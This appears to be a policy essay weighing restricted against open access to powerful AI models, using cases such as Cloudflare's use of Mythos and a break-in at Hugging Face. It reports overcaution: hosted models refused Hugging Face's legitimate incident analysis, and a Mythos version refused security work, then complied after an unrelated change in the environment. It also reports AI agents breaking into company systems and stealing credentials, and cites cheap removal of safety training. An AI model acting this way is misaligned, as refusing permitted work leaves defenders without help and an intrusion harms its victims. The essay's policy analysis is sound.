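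Compared with a public release, Anthropic's restriction on Mythos let Mozilla repair flaws before attackers had the model. Mozilla would also have had Mythos after a public release, so its 271 repairs don't measure the restriction's benefit. If attackers with a public Mythos would have exploited 5% of those flaws before Mozilla repaired them, the restriction protected users from attacks through about 14 flaws. All 271 repairs are relevant only to the decision to give Mozilla access instead of withholding the model from everyone, and even then one has to subtract the flaws that Mozilla would have found with other tools.

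Cloudflare, which protects websites from attack, used Mythos on more than fifty of its own code repositories. According to Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026), other leading models found a fair number of the same flaws but usually couldn't show how an attacker would exploit them. Mythos could combine several minor flaws into one serious attack, then write and run code to prove the attack worked, so engineers spent less time on false alarms. Cloudflare doesn't report how many flaws Mythos found or how many hours it saved, so its account can't be used to quantify the value of legitimate use.

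Other approved teams may gain less. Cloudflare estimates that a single session with a coding agent usefully covers about 0.1% of a 100,000-line repository. It therefore built a system that typically runs about fifty agents at once, each looking for one kind of flaw, while other agents try to disprove the findings. A small company with the same model but no such system would probably find far fewer flaws. The flaws must also be repaired, and when Cloudflare let the model write repairs, a few fixed the original flaw but broke something else.

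Approved users also lost some legitimate use. Cloudflare's version of Mythos lacked the extra safeguards of public models, but it still refused some requests. In one case, it refused to look for flaws in a project, then agreed after an unrelated change to the project's environment.

Both accounts come from partners that Anthropic chose, and Cloudflare sells some of the defences it recommends. The accounts are good evidence of what a skilled team can do with the model, but not of what the average applicant would gain.

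### What an excluded defender lost

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They got in through a malicious dataset, collected passwords and other credentials, and spread through several internal systems over a weekend. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff then tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with leading hosted models. To do this, they had to submit real commands and code from the attack, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. CBS News names Claude Opus and Fable among the models that refused.

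Hugging Face switched to the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own computers, which kept the stolen credentials from leaving the company. It says the AI analysis took hours instead of the usual days. The agents turned out to be OpenAI's. OpenAI confirms that Hugging Face had already begun containing the attack and reconstructing it with open-source models when the two companies made contact.

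This is clear evidence that a false alarm hindered legitimate work, but not of how much, because Hugging Face doesn't report how much time the refusals took. An hour's delay might not have mattered, but a day's could have mattered a great deal if the intruder still had working credentials. A hospital without powerful computers or AI specialists might have had no substitute for the hosted model. One case also can't show how many attackers the same safeguards stopped, and Hugging Face says that its experience is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

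Vetting reduces this kind of loss only for organisations that apply before they need access. Anthropic's Defense Access tier now covers incident response, but its target of two days for a decision is too slow for a company that has just discovered an intruder. Providers could estimate the total loss by asking a random sample of people whose security requests were blocked what they did next and how long it took. If safeguards interrupted 500 genuine investigations a year for six hours each, and each hour cost $10,000, the loss would be $30 million a year.

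Hugging Face lost little because it could use GLM-5.2, but attackers can download that model too. When good open-weight models are available, restricting hosted models therefore blocks less legitimate use but also prevents less harm. Restricting open weights as well would block much more legitimate use, because defenders whom hosted models refuse would have no alternative.

### The case for open weights

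On 24 July 2026, when the American government was already considering action against Chinese open-weight models, a group of companies and organisations published a letter called *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) reported 32 signatories that day, and PPC Land (2026) reported 77 by 27 July. The signatories include Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google and OpenAI.

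The signatories accept that developers lose control of published weights and that altered versions are hard to trace. But they argue that defenders need models comparable to the attackers' to simulate and respond to attacks. Someone with a copy of the weights can respond to an emergency without a provider's filter blocking their requests as misuse. Open weights also let many independent teams look for faults in a model.

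The letter also disputes that closed models are a safe alternative. AsiaOne's *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models* (2026) quotes the letter's warning that closed models can be "breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". If a few providers control the best models, a failure at one of them affects everyone who depends on it. The suspension of Fable 5 in June cut off every customer and was a mild example of this.

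Gomes uses the term "open-weight paradox" for restrictions pushing users to unmonitored tools. He compares it to the smuggling of AI chips under American export controls. One network smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia processors between October 2024 and May 2025. He also points out that closed models are vulnerable. Researchers removed the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a hosted model, by training it further on ten examples for less than $0.20.

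Open weights are also one of the few ways many countries can run a capable model independently. Gomes cites a finding that only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and only 30 of those have the specialised chips that AI needs. Denying open weights to the rest would make them more dependent on foreign providers.

Gomes expects restrictions to backfire only when people have no supervised alternative, and thinks subsidised access to monitored cloud services would keep more of them under supervision. The smuggling shows that people evade the chip controls, but to judge the controls we would also need to know how many chips would have been exported without them.

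### The case for withholding the most capable models

Anthropic didn't sign the letter. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that Amodei denied ever advocating a ban and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He wants compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and controls on powerful chips and large-scale distillation. He considers openness at least as likely to make safety harder as easier, and fears that biology will favour attackers because they could act long before defenders could respond.

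Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, explain why testing a model before publication may not be enough. Testers examine one version, but anyone can then retrain the published weights, remove the safeguards or connect the model to other tools, and nobody has to test the result. Toh and Jain cite a study that removed the safety training from Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, for under $200 of computing. They accept that people can attack a hosted model in a similar way if the provider lets customers train it further, but the provider can detect this and revoke access.

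Toh and Jain want to keep weights open for less capable models. They value private use, independent auditing and adaptation to neglected languages. For the most capable models, they would allow only recorded access for vetted organisations.

Because publication is irreversible, it can be better to wait even when immediate publication looks beneficial on average. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of being dangerous, in which case publishing it would cause $10 billion of harm. Otherwise, publication would bring $1 billion of benefits. The average result of publishing at once is

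0.95 × $1 billion − 0.05 × $10 billion = $450 million.

Six months of testing would delay the benefits and reduce them to $800 million. If the tests identified every dangerous model and the developer published only safe ones, the average result would be 0.95 × $800 million = $760 million. Waiting is still better if the tests catch more than 38% of dangerous models. The advantage disappears if another developer publishes an equally dangerous model during those six months.

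### Which facts would settle the dispute

Both sides have commercial interests. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. But OpenAI and Google, which also sell access to closed models, signed the letter. The two sides mostly agree that a complete ban on open weights would be wrong, and much of the remaining disagreement is about facts.

The letter and Amodei disagree about whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. The letter's main examples come from software, where the skill used to find a flaw also helps repair it, while Amodei's come from biology, where a model might help someone make a virus much sooner than it helps a country produce and distribute a vaccine. Each view could be right for its own field, which is a reason to set different rules for different capabilities.

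The value of withholding weights also depends on how many malicious users would go without a capable model if nobody published one. Withholding weights prevents real harm if most would give up, but mainly hurts legitimate users if nearly all would steal a copy, get past a hosted model's safeguards or use a foreign model. Matching banned users across providers, as described earlier, would help to estimate how many would give up, although it would miss people who use private copies.

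Amodei wants evidence from rigorous testing before release to answer the question about attackers and defenders. That can work only if the tests also predict what people will be able to do with altered versions of a model. Researchers could check this by testing a model before release and its most capable public derivatives six months later. If the derivatives were often much more dangerous than the tests had predicted, the case for withholding weights would be stronger.

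### When the harm is rare

Nobody can judge a restriction on virology by counting pandemics. Suppose that serious incidents happen independently of one another at an average rate of λ a year. The chance of having none in five years is

e^(−5λ),

which falls to 5% when λ is about 0.6. After five years without an incident, the 95% upper bound on the rate is therefore still about 0.6 a year, or one incident every 20 months. Getting the bound down to 0.01 a year would take about 300 years without an incident. The calculation also assumes a constant rate, but the models available five years ago were much weaker than current ones.

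A period without incidents is also poor evidence that a restriction worked, because it would be unsurprising even without the restriction. If a restriction halved the rate of incidents from 0.2 to 0.1 a year, the chance of five years without an incident would rise from 37% to 61%.

A break-even calculation asks instead how much a restriction would have to achieve to justify its cost. If a restriction costs $200 million a year, including lost legitimate use, and the harm in question would cost $100 billion, it breaks even when it reduces the yearly chance of that harm by

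$200 million / $100 billion = 0.002,

or 0.2 percentage points. A reduction from 1% to 0.8% would be enough. To detect that difference reliably from the incident record alone, we would need about 35,000 years with the restriction and another 35,000 without it.

The calculation shows what we would have to believe to support the restriction, but not whether it is true. Estimates of the separate links can help. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that someone makes a serious attempt, a model raises the chance of success from 3% to 6%, and the restriction denies the model to half of those who would try. It then reduces the yearly chance of harm by

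0.10 × 0.03 × 0.5 = 0.0015,

or 0.15 percentage points. The expected benefit is $150 million, so the restriction falls $50 million short. It would break even if it kept the model from two-thirds of attackers. Researchers can study uplift with trials and evasion with test accounts, so both can be measured much better than the rate of disasters.

The answer also depends heavily on the assumed damage. To break even, the restriction would need to reduce the risk by 0.02 percentage points if the harm would cost $1 trillion, or by two percentage points if it would cost $10 billion. A government might reasonably pay more than the break-even amount to avoid a catastrophe, just as people pay more for insurance than they expect to claim. But that doesn't justify every restriction on something that could conceivably cause a disaster, because the restriction might reduce the risk by almost nothing.

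### Near misses, expert estimates and advance predictions

Near misses, such as a plot that the police stop in time, are more common than disasters and so provide more data. But it is hard to know how many near misses to expect for each disaster. Ten near misses a year would imply a disaster every five years if there were one disaster for every 50 near misses, but only one every 500 years if there were one for every 5,000. Counts of near misses also rise when detection improves, as counts of closed accounts do. Investigators may never resolve some cases.

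A near miss is evidence for a restriction only if that restriction could have prevented it. The attack on Hugging Face showed that AI agents can carry out a serious break-in. But OpenAI was evaluating its own agents at the time, so limiting which customers could use the model would not have stopped the attack.

Expert estimates can cover events that have never happened, but their accuracy is hard to check, and forecasts for the laboratory trial were much too high. The way the estimates are combined can also decide whether a restriction passes the 0.2-point test. If nine experts think that a restriction reduces the yearly risk by 0.05 percentage points and one thinks it is 3 points, the average is 0.345, which passes, but the median is 0.05, which fails. Asking experts separately about attempts, uplift and evasion is more useful, because evidence on those can later show who was wrong.

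Predictions written down in advance stop people from reinterpreting an event to fit what they already believed. In October 2026, the Belfer Center published *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, by Stephen Casper, Antonia Juelich and others. It examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a cyber, biological or chemical attack, and ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major attack may occur.

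These predictions could be very useful after an attack, since both sides of the open-weights dispute would probably claim that it proved them right. Until then, they can't show whether a restriction is working, because they concern how an attack may happen, and a long period without one neither confirms nor refutes them. A single attack would also be weak evidence, since all nine predictions could come true because of one unusual group of attackers, and the next attack could be quite different.

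Governments and companies could also make predictions that can be tested without a catastrophe. For instance, before restricting a hacking model, a government could predict that attacks using the kinds of flaw the model is best at finding will rise by at least 30% within six months of the release of an equally capable open-weight model. It would have to specify in advance which reports to count and which other attacks to use for comparison. If no such rise followed, that would suggest the restriction had prevented less harm than the government thought, unless defenders had used the delay to fix most of the flaws. The government should therefore also predict how many flaws will be fixed.
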